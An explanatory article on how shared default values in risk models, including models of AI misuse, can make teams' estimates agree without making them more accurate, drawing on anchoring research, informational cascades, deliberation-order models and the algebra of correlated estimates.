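# Spurious convergence from default values in shared risk models

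## Shared risk models, default values and agreement without learning

A risk model is a set of formulas that estimates how likely or how large a harm is from inputs such as the number of attacks attempted in a year and the chance that each succeeds. Engineers have used such models for nuclear reactors since the 1970s, regulators use them for toxic chemicals, and researchers have more recently started to build them for the misuse of artificial intelligence. When several teams estimate a risk with the same model, their answers may converge because the teams learned something about the risk, or because every team stayed at or near the default values supplied with the model. Agreement that comes only from these shared values is called spurious convergence. It reduces the differences between the teams' estimates without reducing their expected error.

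The simplest risk models multiply. For Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a risk is the product of three terms: how often something sets off a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the size of the harm that results. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same structure for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each route *j* by which harm could come about, they write

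E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j

where N_j is the number of attempts a year, P_j the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h_j the expected harm per success, in a unit fixed beforehand such as dollars. They work the formula out once with AI assistance and once without, and the difference, summed over all routes, is the harm they attribute to AI. Each numerical input is a parameter. Some parameters are products themselves: an intruder who must get through five stages of a computer network succeeds only by getting through every one, so P_j is a string of five probabilities multiplied together.

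Errors also multiply. A team whose estimates are ten times too high on each of three parameters ends up a thousand times too high, and mistakes of that size are easy to make for events that have never happened. Simon French's lecture slides on risk analysis, *Expert judgment*, list three sources for the numbers: hard data where possible, carefully assessed expert judgement in some cases, and "implicit, unnoticed expert judgement in many cases".

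### Why organisations want a common model

Companies that develop advanced AI set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anterola and colleagues found that these thresholds differ in scope and precision, and that companies often check them with internal tests. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether an AI system has crossed a threshold or which of two companies is stricter, and a company with weak thresholds can claim to meet much the same commitments as its competitors. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum and a shared measurement procedure, which third parties could audit. Any company could still set itself a stricter limit.

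The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but it does not define the term, and specialists have reached no consensus on it, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. If several groups model the same scenario with differently built models, their outputs are hard to compare. Shared components, such as a common list of the steps in a cyberattack, would make comparison easier and spare each group from redoing the others' work. The groups would have to agree on those components, and someone would have to keep them up to date.

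A common formula also helps people find out what they disagree about. Two analysts who both expect AI to raise cyber damage "significantly" may mean very different things. Once they fill in the same formula, they may discover that they agree on the number of attempts but differ tenfold on the chance of success. Murray and colleagues add that a number is easier to prove wrong than a word like "significantly". If a model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly statistics do not change, its builders know they should review it.

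Governments have taken up the idea of shared risk assessment. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) called for a "shared scientific basis" because independent evaluators can replicate and verify reproducible work, but left each member free to adapt its own methods. On 9 November 2026, nine states and nine companies, including France, the United Kingdom, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl. They committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models and managing their risks, and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standardised format. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The declaration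 contains no risk formula or parameter values, so it is too early to say how much the common framework will rely on shared numbers.

### Default values

A default value is the value that a model or its manual supplies for a parameter and that applies unless the user changes it. A typical default in toxicology is that people differ no more than tenfold in their response to a substance. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, an advisory body on science, urged US federal agencies to decide in advance which assumptions to use where data were lacking. The Council's *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2007) explains that otherwise analysts could choose assumptions case by case to get the result someone wanted.

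The same review says that relevant data always take precedence over a default, and that agencies should permit departures where science supports them. It acknowledges that departures have gone badly in practice because every proposed replacement leads to a dispute over whether its evidence is rigorous enough. Keeping the default avoids this dispute, which is one reason to expect defaults to remain in use even after researchers fill the gaps in knowledge that made them necessary.

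*Options for Dealing with Uncertainties*, a National Academies appendix on assessing the risks of nutrients, compares written defaults with other approaches in a table. It lists the resolution of scientific disagreements "by resort to defaults" as an advantage and the "danger that uncertainties will be overlooked" as a disadvantage. Both seem to describe the same event. A rule that ends the argument is very useful to an agency that must set a safe limit this year, but it leaves the scientific question as open as before, and a reader who sees only the matching results will have trouble noticing that.

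Values can also become defaults without anyone deciding that they should. Anterola and colleagues state that all the parameter values in their cyber model are their own prior estimates, given for illustration, and that a mature version would replace them with incident data and formally elicited expert estimates. A team in a hurry could still copy the values without the warning.

### Three teams and one formula

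Suppose three teams estimate the number of catastrophes per year from some kind of attack. Each team multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the chance that a success becomes catastrophic.

Team A expects one attempt a year, a 1 in 100 chance of success and a 1 in 10 chance that a success turns catastrophic. That makes 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 catastrophes a year, or one every thousand years. Team B expects more and better attackers, so its estimate is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, or one every ten years. Team C thinks that attempts are rare and that successes seldom get out of hand, so its estimate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one every hundred thousand years. The highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest.

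Now an organisation publishes the formula with a default of 1 for the attempts and 0.01 for the chance of success, and all three teams adopt both. Teams A and B arrive at 0.001 and team C at 0.0001. The range has shrunk from 10,000-fold to tenfold, and the remaining difference comes from the one parameter without a default. The range shrank because teams B and C stopped reporting part of what they believe, not because anyone observed an attack, ran a test or read anything new.

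The organisation could just as well have chosen team B's values, 10 and 0.1. The three results would then have been 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, again a tenfold range but at a level a hundred times higher. An outsider who looked only at how well the teams agreed would find the two sets of results equally convincing.

Whether the defaults bring the teams closer to the truth depends on the true rate. If it is 0.1 a year, the teams' own values miss by two, zero and four factors of ten, an average of 2, while the original defaults miss by two, two and three, an average of about 2.3. The error grows even though the spread collapses. If the true rate is 0.001 instead, switching to the defaults cuts the average miss from about 1.3 to about 0.3. The estimates made with the defaults span the same tenfold range in both cases. A default can be close to the truth by luck, but expecting it to be close requires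 some reason to think that whoever chose it knew something about the true rate. This is why the definition of spurious convergence refers to expected error rather than the error in a single case.

### Two routes to a shared number

The simplest way for teams to agree without learning is to leave the default unchanged. A team may lack the time or data to choose a better value, or may not want to justify a change. But an outsider can't easily tell why a team kept the default. Team A's own values matched the defaults of 1 and 0.01 from the start, so its completed form looks exactly like that of a team that never considered them.

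The other route is to move away from the default, but too little. The default then acts as an anchor, a number that people see before estimating and that pulls their estimate towards it. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes adjustment from an anchor as one of three mental shortcuts that are usually useful but lead to predictable errors. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* describes one way this can happen, in which people start from the information that comes to mind and stop adjusting at the first value that seems plausible, which may not be the best estimate.

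Team B, for instance, thinks the default of one attempt a year is too low. Without a default it would have answered 10, but it finds anything from 3 upwards plausible, so it moves up from 1 and stops at 3. In the same way, it raises the chance of success from 0.01 to only 0.03. Team C moves down from one attempt a year and stops at 0.3, though without a default it would have answered 0.1. The range is now about 300-fold.

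| Team | Own values | Both defaults kept | Adjusted too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| C | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Highest divided by lowest | 10,000 | 10 | 300 |

*Catastrophes per year in the invented example, with defaults of 1 attempt and a 0.01 chance of success.*

This route is harder to detect. Team B overrode both defaults and team C overrode the only one it disagreed with, so an auditor who counted the changes would conclude that the teams had used their own judgement, which is partly true. A published figure or a colleague's estimate can also act as an anchor. So might the baseline value that some AI risk models set for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, before experts judge what AI adds.

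### Agreement that rests on evidence

Convergence is genuine when teams accept a value because of the evidence for it. Suppose someone publishes reliable records showing 20 attempts in the past 20 years. Teams B and C read them, find them sound and change their figure to one attempt a year. They now have the same figure as a team that kept the default, and their model outputs may match exactly. But the teams would have responded differently to other records. If the records had shown 200 attempts, Teams B and C would have changed their figure to 10 a year, while the team that kept the default would still have used 1.

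Many real cases fall in between. A team may keep a default because it has good reason to trust the people who set it, which is often sensible for a team without its own data. *Default and Inference Options*, a paper on regulatory practice, suggests calling a value a "default option" if it rests on policy and an "inference option" if it rests on science and professional consensus. Teams that adopt an inference option on trust can gain real knowledge from it. Even then, three teams that rely on one source have only that one source's evidence between them, and the statistics of correlated estimates can quantify the loss. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues argue that convergent results from models raise confidence when the models rest on *different* assumptions. Teams that share both the formula and its defaults do not meet that condition.

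When estimates converge, their spread falls, but their error may not. Spread can be measured by comparing the estimates with each other, whereas measuring error requires a true value. No such value exists for catastrophes involving AI. Jackson and colleagues observe that these events have not happened, and that waiting for them in order to check the models would defeat the purpose of having models. The most direct evidence on spurious convergence therefore has to come from settings where the answer is known or was later discovered, such as laboratory quiz questions, test questions put to expert panels, and quantities that scientists later measured more precisely.

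## What agreement among estimates can and cannot show

Simple algebra shows exactly how a shared default changes the spread and the error of the teams' estimates. The algebra is easiest on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where 0.001 becomes −3 and 0.1 becomes −1, because the multiplications in a risk model become sums. The scale also suits estimates of rare harms, which tend to differ by factors rather than by fixed amounts.

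### The pull of a default

Suppose *n* teams estimate a quantity whose true value on the log scale is T. Each team's own estimate is T plus an error. The errors are independent of each other, have no tendency to fall on one side, and have variance σ². The variance is the average squared error, and its square root σ, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical miss. Every team then sees a default *d* and reports a mixture:

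report = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × d

The weight *w* measures how strongly the default pulls a team's estimate. A team with w = 0 ignores the default, a team with w = 1 copies it, and a team with w = 0.5 reports a value halfway between the default and the estimate it would have made on its own.

If two teams give the default *d* the same weight *w*, both reports contain the term w × d, which cancels when one report is subtracted from the other. The gap between the reports is therefore 1 − w times the gap between the teams' own estimates. With w = 0.5, the gap halves whether the default is exactly right or wrong by a factor of a million.

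The error of the group's average does depend on *d*. One part of it is what remains of the teams' own errors, and averaging over *n* teams shrinks that part. The other part is the error of the default, and averaging does nothing to it because every report contains it. The expected squared error of the average is

(1 − w)² σ²/n + w² (d − T)²

Without a default it would have been σ²/n. Setting the first expression below the second and rearranging gives the condition under which the default helps:

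(d − T)² < ((2 − w)/w) × σ²/n

If ten teams each move their estimates halfway to the default, the right-hand side is 3 × σ²/10, so the default must lie within about 0.55σ of the truth. If σ is half a log unit, so that a typical team is off by a factor of about three, the default must be within a factor of about 1.9 of the truth.

| Pull *w* | One team | Ten teams | A hundred teams |
|---|---|---|---|
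| 0.1 | 4.36σ | 1.38σ | 0.44σ |
| 0.25 | 2.65σ | 0.84σ | 0.26σ |
| 0.5 | 1.73σ | 0.55σ | 0.17σ |
| 1 | 1.00σ | 0.32σ | 0.10σ |

*The largest error a default can have and still improve the average estimate.*

The condition gets stricter as the group grows, so a default can improve each team's estimate while making the group's average worse. If a default misses by σ, about as much as a typical team would, a single team that moves its estimate halfway towards the default cuts its expected squared error from σ² to 0.5σ². But if ten teams do so, the expected squared error of their average rises from 0.1σ² to 0.275σ². Averaging largely cancels the teams' separate errors, but it can't cancel the error they all take from the default.

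Nobody can check the condition directly when T is unknown, but it can be turned into a condition on the evidence behind the default. If the default is an unbiased estimate, independent of the teams' estimates and as accurate as the average of *m* teams, it lowers the group's expected error only when *m* is greater than n × w/(2 − w). For ten teams that move halfway to the default, the default must be more accurate than the average of 3.3 teams. For ten teams that copy it, it must be more accurate than the average of all ten. An organisation can try to find out whether its default meets that standard by tracing where the number came from.

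### How many estimates a group really has

Apart from using the same default, teams may share errors because they learned from the same textbook or fitted their estimates to the same data. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources like these carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on this number tend to be "remarkably low".

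The simplest case has *n* equally accurate estimates, with the same correlation ρ between the errors of every pair. The variance of their average is then σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. To reach the same variance with independent estimates would take

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

of them, and this is the effective number of independent estimates. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred count as 1.98, and no number of them can ever count as more than two, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as the group grows. The second expert adds a third of an independent estimate to the first, and the next eight together add just under half. Even at a correlation of 0.1 the ceiling is ten.

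Real groups are more complicated. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, gave the effective number exactly for some forms of dependence and only upper and lower bounds for others. He concluded that whoever combines the opinions should either train experts to give relatively independent opinions or use a method that accounts for the dependence. The second option requires a value for the correlation. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a model for merging dependent forecasts and describes the merged forecast as quite sensitive to that value.

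A single set of answers is not enough to measure the correlation between the teams' errors. An error common to all the teams moves every estimate in the same direction, so it doesn't affect the differences between them. Correlation also makes the estimates look more accurate, because their expected spread falls as the shared proportion of the error grows. With ten estimates and a correlation of 0.5, an analyst who assumes independence and works from the observed spread would put the typical error of the average at about 0.22σ, but the actual figure is 0.74σ. To measure the correlation, the organisation needs to compare the teams' estimates on many questions with known answers and check whether they tend to miss in the same direction.

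### Defaults in a product of five parameters

Default values can greatly narrow the spread of estimates when they cover several parameters of a risk model. Suppose a model multiplies five parameters, and the teams' own values for each scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.5 log units. If the errors are independent, their variances add to 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, so the final answer has a standard deviation of √1.25 ≈ 1.12 log units, or a factor of about 13.

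The organisation now supplies defaults for four of the parameters and every team keeps them. Only the fifth still varies, so the standard deviation between teams falls from 1.12 to 0.5. The effect on error depends on how much the person who chose the defaults knew. If that person knew about as much as an average team, each default is typically off by 0.5 units in an unknown direction, and the four together are typically off by 1.0. Adding the team's own error on the fifth parameter gives each team a typical error of √(1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.12 units, the same as before. The spread has fallen by more than half with no fall in expected error, so the convergence is spurious.

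The defaults make the average of ten teams' estimates much less accurate. If the teams had used their own values, the average's typical error would have been 1.12/√10 = 0.35 units, a factor of about 2.3. With the four defaults it is 1.01 units, a factor of ten, because the teams' errors have a correlation of 0.8 and their ten estimates carry only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. For the average to be as accurate as before, each default would have to be as accurate as the average of all ten teams' own values for that parameter, which is a high standard for a number included in a manual to get users started.

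The calculation also assumes that errors in the defaults partly offset each other. If the same cautious person set all four defaults half a unit too high, the errors would add up to two units, and the defaults alone would make every team's answer a hundred times too high.

### Teams that can see earlier answers

In the formula, each team sees only the default and then answers on its own. In practice, teams often also know what others have already chosen. Two papers from 1992 show how agreement can build up when people see earlier choices, even if they reason correctly and have no wish to conform.

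*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone initially believes that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has one private hint, all equally reliable, and 99 of the hints favour restaurant B. The person with the only hint for A goes first and enters A. The second person can infer the first one's hint from that choice. It cancels her own hint for B, so she relies on the 51% and enters A as well. She would have entered A whatever her hint was, so her choice gives the third person no new information. The third person is in the same position as the second, and so is everyone after. All hundred eat at A, although their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better.

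If the second person had acted on her own hint, the third would have learned of it and gone to B, and the rest would have followed. Her decision made sense for her but left everyone behind her in the queue worse off.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's action no longer depends on that person's private information. In the paper's basic example, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has an imperfect private signal about which it is, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. If the first two people both adopt, the third adopts even with an unfavourable signal, and so does everyone after. Even when the signals are almost worthless, the chance that no cascade has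 started after ten people is below 0.1%.

Cascades are also often wrong. If each person's signal is right 75% of the time, the cascade settles on the correct choice 81% of the time, so a queue of a thousand people is only six percentage points more likely to be right than its first member. A simple majority vote among a hundred people with independent signals of that quality would almost never be wrong.

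Keeping or replacing a default is the same kind of yes-or-no decision. A team that knows several respected groups have kept a value may reasonably set aside its own doubts, and the next team then counts one more group in the value's favour. If so, a default that fifty organisations have kept may have no more evidence behind it than the first two or three decisions supplied. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that a small amount of new public evidence can overturn a cascade of any length, because it only has to outweigh those few early signals. But they also show that noisy public information released before the first decision can leave some people worse off, because the early decisions then reveal less about what the early movers knew. A default of uncertain quality, published before any team has answered, may well be information of this kind.

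Cascade theory applies less well to the numbers teams choose. A team that replaces a default of 1 with 3 shows that it thinks the value is higher, so its answer still contains some of its private information. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that with a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the right one. Herds do form in Banerjee's full model, where the options fill a continuous line, but only the exact right point earns a reward there, whereas a risk estimate that is nearly right is still useful. Cascades therefore explain why teams leave a default untouched better than they explain why teams adjust it too little.

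Both papers suggest hiding early answers for a while. Banerjee shows that people who do not yet know their place in the queue may all prefer a rule that stops the first few from seeing one another's choices. Publishing reasons would also help, because cascades arise in these models when people see others' choices but not the information behind them. In the restaurant example, a list of the hundred hints would have shown people which restaurant to choose.

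### The advantage of speaking first

Experts on a panel do explain their views, and they can revise them more than once. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, asked whether speaking order still matters under those conditions. In their model, each group member starts with a private value for some quantity. The first member announces hers, and all the others revise theirs. Then the second member announces his current value, and so on in rounds until the group agrees. In the simplest version, everyone considers everyone else equally reliable, so each listener moves exactly halfway towards the speaker's value.

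Suppose three members start at −3, −1 and −5 on the log scale and speak in that order. After the first speaks, the others move to −2 and −4. The second announces −2, which moves the first to −2.5 and the third to −3. The third then announces −3, and the round ends with the members at −2.75, −2.5 and −3. Further rounds bring them together at about −2.71.

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that such a group always reaches a consensus, and that each speaker's starting value counts half as much in it as the previous speaker's. In a group of three, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. In a group of ten, the first speaker has just over half of the weight and the last has about a thousandth. The same three people could reach a consensus as low as −3.86 or as high as −2.14, a fifty-fold difference, depending only on the order in which they speak. If the starting values are independent and equally accurate,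 these weights make the consensus of ten members only as accurate as a plain average of three, and adding more members hardly changes that.

This is because the second speaker has already moved his estimate halfway to the first speaker's before he speaks. His listeners treat his value as a separate opinion, so they count the first speaker's value again. A listener who kept track of this could correct for it, so these deliberators are rational only in a limited sense. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad call them "boundedly" rational and acknowledge that philosophers dispute the rule of meeting an equal halfway.

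Another simulation used groups whose members differed in reliability. Listeners imperfectly sorted speakers into high, medium and low reliability, and gave more weight to those they ranked above themselves. In 100,000 runs of each set-up, the simulation recorded how often the consensus ended closest to the first speaker's starting value. The first speaker kept an advantage even with a reliability of 0.6 when all the others had 0.9. A highly reliable member had much less influence when speaking in the middle or at the end than when speaking first. Finer judgements of reliability reduced an unreliable first speaker's advantage but did not remove it.

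A follow-up by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, compared the effects of speaking order and social influence in simulated groups of 3 to 99 people who ranked three options. In groups of three, the final ranking was closest, ties included, to the first speaker's original ranking in 54% of runs, and to that of the person the others gave the most weight in 63.6%. In larger groups, the first speaker had more influence than the person given the most weight. In groups of about 26 or more, the first speaker's figure stayed at 35–37%, compared with about 8% for someone who neither spoke first nor had the most weight.

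All of this is theory. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad searched the literature and found no established empirical evidence for the effect, only anecdotes and some hints from research on company boards. If real panels do behave this way, a default printed on the form has the influence of a first speaker who never changes their estimate. Under the halfway rule, a default shown once at the start takes half of the total weight. If the organisers show it again in every round, the group ends up at the default, whatever its members initially believed.

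### When teams should move towards the default

Giving weight to a default is often good Bayesian reasoning, because a team that ignores a default based on evidence discards information. By the earlier formula, when the default is as accurate as the average of *m* teams, a single team minimises its own expected error by giving it a weight of m/(m + 1). That weight is 0.5 when the default is as accurate as one other team's estimate and 0.9 when it is as accurate as the average of nine, so a strong pull toward a default does not prove poor judgement.

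Teams that share a default can mislead someone who combines their estimates. Suppose ten teams each average their own estimate with a default that is as informative as one team's estimate, as they should. Each team's expected squared error falls from σ² to 0.5σ². An outsider who assumes the ten reports are independent divides by ten and concludes that their average has an expected squared error of 0.05σ². The actual figure is 0.275σ², more than five times as large, because all ten reports contain the same error from the default. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the ten reports are only as informative as about 1.8 independent ones.

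The default contained only one team's worth of evidence but entered the average ten times. For the average to be as accurate as possible, the default's weight in it should have been only m/(m + n), which is 1/11. No team made a mistake, but the weight that is best for a team's own answer is too large for an answer that will be averaged with nine others. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies the general problem of a decision maker who consults experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information.

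The organiser can avoid this problem by collecting each team's own estimate before showing the default, and then counting the default once. If the teams have already seen the default, d, and the organiser knows the weight *w* they gave it, the organiser can recover each team's own estimate by subtracting w × d from its report and dividing by 1 − w. This works for any team that moved only part of the way to the default, but not for a team that copied it, because that team's report contains no information about its own estimate.

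### Giving teams different defaults

To find *w*, the organiser can randomly assign half the teams a form with one default and the other half an otherwise identical form with a different default. Random assignment should make the two groups' knowledge similar on average, so a systematic difference between their answers must come from the default. The slope is the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the difference between the two defaults. Psychologists have measured this in people for decades and call it the anchoring index.

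Suppose the two defaults for the chance that an attack succeeds are 1% and 10%, and the groups' estimates, averaged on the log scale, are 2% and 4%. The defaults are one log unit apart and the averages are 0.30 log units apart, so *w* is about 0.30. If every team gave the default the same weight, the formula also gives the average estimate without a default, about 2.7%. A third group with no default on its form would be a good way to check that figure. Researchers have to choose the scale in advance, because the same answers give a *w* of only 0.22 in percentage points.

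A slope near zero means that the default on the form had little effect, so any agreement between the teams has another source. That source could be good evidence, or it could be something else the teams shared, such as a well-known paper, which the test would not detect. A slope near one means that the teams would have agreed on almost any number the form supplied. An intermediate slope can arise in different ways. With a slope of 0.30, every team may have moved about 30% of the way toward the default, or three in ten may have copied it while the others ignored it. The individual answers usually show which happened, because copying leaves a cluster at exactly the default.

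The Bayesian objection also applies here. Teams that don't know their default was picked by chance may sensibly assume that an expert chose it, and a positive slope then shows trust in the default rather than carelessness. Researchers can separate the two by giving both groups the same evidence but different defaults, and telling them that the default is only a placeholder. Any slope that remains cannot reflect evidence, because the default provides none.

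Small panels are unlikely to give a clear answer. If the teams' own estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 log units and each group has ten teams, a measured slope of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.16, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. Using forty teams in each group would halve the standard error, as would setting the defaults a hundredfold apart instead of tenfold, provided the teams did not dismiss the more extreme default as absurd.

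## Laboratory experiments on anchors, defaults and other people's estimates

For about fifty years, psychologists have given randomly assigned groups different starting numbers and compared their answers, mostly on quiz questions. These experiments measure how far a shared number moves people's estimates toward it. Fewer experiments also record whether the estimates become more similar and more accurate, and most of those let people see each other's answers.

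### How strongly an anchor pulls

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. The anchoring index, calculated from medians instead of averages, is 20/55, or 0.36 (0.31 on a logarithmic scale). The wheel's number was not evidence about the United Nations, so participants had no good reason to move towards it. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

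People also anchor on numbers inside the problem. In another experiment, most participants chose to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven-draw bet wins only 48% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the 90% and adjust downwards too little. This favours risk models, because users don't have to guess the product when a formula multiplies the probabilities of an attack's stages.

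Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) developed a more systematic method. A calibration group first estimated each quantity without an anchor. Other participants then saw an anchor taken from the 15th or 85th percentile of that group's answers, judged whether the true value was higher or lower, and gave their own estimates. *What have I just done?* recounts an example in which people gave higher estimates of the Mississippi River's length when the first question mentioned 2,000 miles than when it mentioned 70.

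The Many Labs project repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions on a much larger scale. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 6,344 people in 36 samples from several countries. Participants saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, and then estimated a quantity. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 2.42 standard deviations on the number of babies born per day in the United States, 2.23 on the height of Mount Everest, 1.79 on the population of Chicago and 1.17 on the distance from San Francisco to New York. All four effects were statistically significant in every sample. In the same project, two well-known experiments on subtle cues, one with images of flags and one with images of money, failed to replicate.

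Cohen's d, a gap measured in standard deviations, depends on how far apart the anchors are, so it must be converted before it can be compared with an anchoring index. Klein and colleagues put the original 1995 effect at 0.93. The anchors were the 15th and 85th percentiles of the calibration group's answers, which are 2.07 standard deviations apart if those answers followed a normal curve. The index was then about 0.45 if anchoring left the spread of answers unchanged, or about 0.31 if everyone gave the anchor the same weight and the spread shrank accordingly. This rough conversion gives a pull *w* in the same range as the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

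Some samples show smaller effects than those in Many Labs. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* describes a study that repeated the Chicago question with 854 online participants, whose answers ranged from 1.2 to 50 billion. After the researchers converted the answers to ranks, the anchor explained only 2–3% of the variation in two of the groups. It had no significant effect in a third group, whose members the recruitment platform had blocked. Careless answers add a lot of noise, and an anchor can't influence people who don't read the question.

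### Arbitrary and plausible anchors

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 effect sizes and found an average gap of 0.825 standard deviations between the answers of high-anchor and low-anchor groups. With that gap, the average person in the high-anchor group would give a higher answer than about 80% of the low-anchor group. The effect remained large after corrections for publication bias, but it varied widely between studies. It was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, came from a different dimension (such as a weight before a question about length), or appeared nearby without people being asked to compare it with the quantity they were estimating.

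The evidence for anchoring is weakest when people only happen to see a number. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) argues that this effect does not hold up, and notes that David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a meta-analysis and new experiments. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people will pay for goods, found only a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments.

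Random numbers can still influence people's estimates when people attend to them. In a randomised trial, *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, participants read about a patient with chronic pain, and some spun a wheel programmed to stop at 8, at 2 or at a letter. Those who got an 8 rated the patient's pain much higher than the other groups, and those who got a 2 gave the lowest ratings. Landing on a letter made no difference compared with not spinning.

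*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested what makes anchors stronger by varying the conditions within a single preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. This gives better evidence than comparing published studies, which differ in many respects at once. More extreme anchors and a distracting mental task increased the effect. The effect was weaker when anchors were less informative about the answer or when participants thought they knew the topic well. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* found in 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults that people anchor more when their own judgement is less precise, because a wider range of answers then seems plausible.

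These results suggest that default values in a risk model should be strong anchors. A default is in the right unit, it comes from people who seem to know the subject, and it often concerns an event so rare that plausible estimates span several factors of ten. But the stronger effect of informative anchors partly reflects good reasoning. Chapman (2002) gives the example of an owner who prices a chair by starting from the price of a similar one at an antique dealer's and adjusting for the difference in quality. This works well unless the dealer's chair is valuable for a reason the owner doesn't allow for, such as a designer's signature.

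Professional experience offers limited protection against anchoring. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents inspect a house and gave them different asking prices, and the agents' valuations followed the asking price. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, describes a 2001 study in which the prosecutor's demand influenced the sentences chosen by trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. An asking price or a prosecutor's demand normally contains some information, so these professionals may have had reason to use it. But in experiments by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), legal professionals still gave longer sentences after a higher demand when they knew it had been set at random, even when they had rolled the dice themselves.

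### Why a strong pull may not produce agreement

An anchoring index doesn't show whether a shared anchor brings people's estimates closer together. A shared anchor does this if everyone gives it the same weight, but some people may give it more weight than others.

Suppose that teams' own estimates of a probability average 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 log units, and that half the teams copy a default while the other half ignore it. The average weight on the default is then 0.5, whatever its value. If the default is 1%, the standard deviation of the reports falls to 0.35. If the default is 0.01%, the standard deviation rises to 1.06 because the reports form two clusters. A default is therefore most likely to produce agreement when it is close to what most teams already believed, which is also when they have the least reason to question it.

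An organiser who knew how strongly each person reacts to anchors could correct the individual answers, but nobody has found a good way to measure this. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* pooled data from many tests of susceptibility and found that most had very low reliability. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* compared four ways of scoring people on 18 questions, and even the best was very unreliable. Anchors clearly affect groups' answers, but a person's susceptibility score on one set of questions barely predicts their score on another.

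### Why people keep defaults

Anchoring experiments usually require participants to give their own number, whereas a user can leave a default unchanged. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-out choice, where people got an option unless they declined it, with an opt-in choice, where they had to ask for it. The choices typically concerned organ donation, pension plans and green products.

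Making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In the 38 datasets with yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points. Results varied greatly. Uptake rose significantly in 46 datasets, did not change significantly in ten and fell significantly in two. Defaults had more influence on consumer choices and less on environmental ones.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations:

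- **Effort:** keeping the default takes less work than choosing something else.
- **Implied endorsement:** people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- **Reference point:** people treat the default as the existing state of affairs and judge any alternative by what they would lose.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each mechanism. Defaults worked better in studies that scored high on endorsement or on the reference point, while the effort score made no difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against dismissing effort on this basis, since few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Institutions do vary this in practice. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. The reference-point result is also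 fragile, because it lost statistical significance under a stricter calculation.

All three mechanisms could operate in a risk model. Endorsement seems the most likely, because a value published by a respected organisation looks like advice even if the manual labels it an illustration. Most of the effort of changing a value is in finding and defending a replacement, which may take weeks. The reference-point explanation fits less well, since nobody owns a parameter value or loses anything by changing it. Still, a team may feel that it has to explain why its result is five times the standard one, even though the standard result needs just as much explanation.

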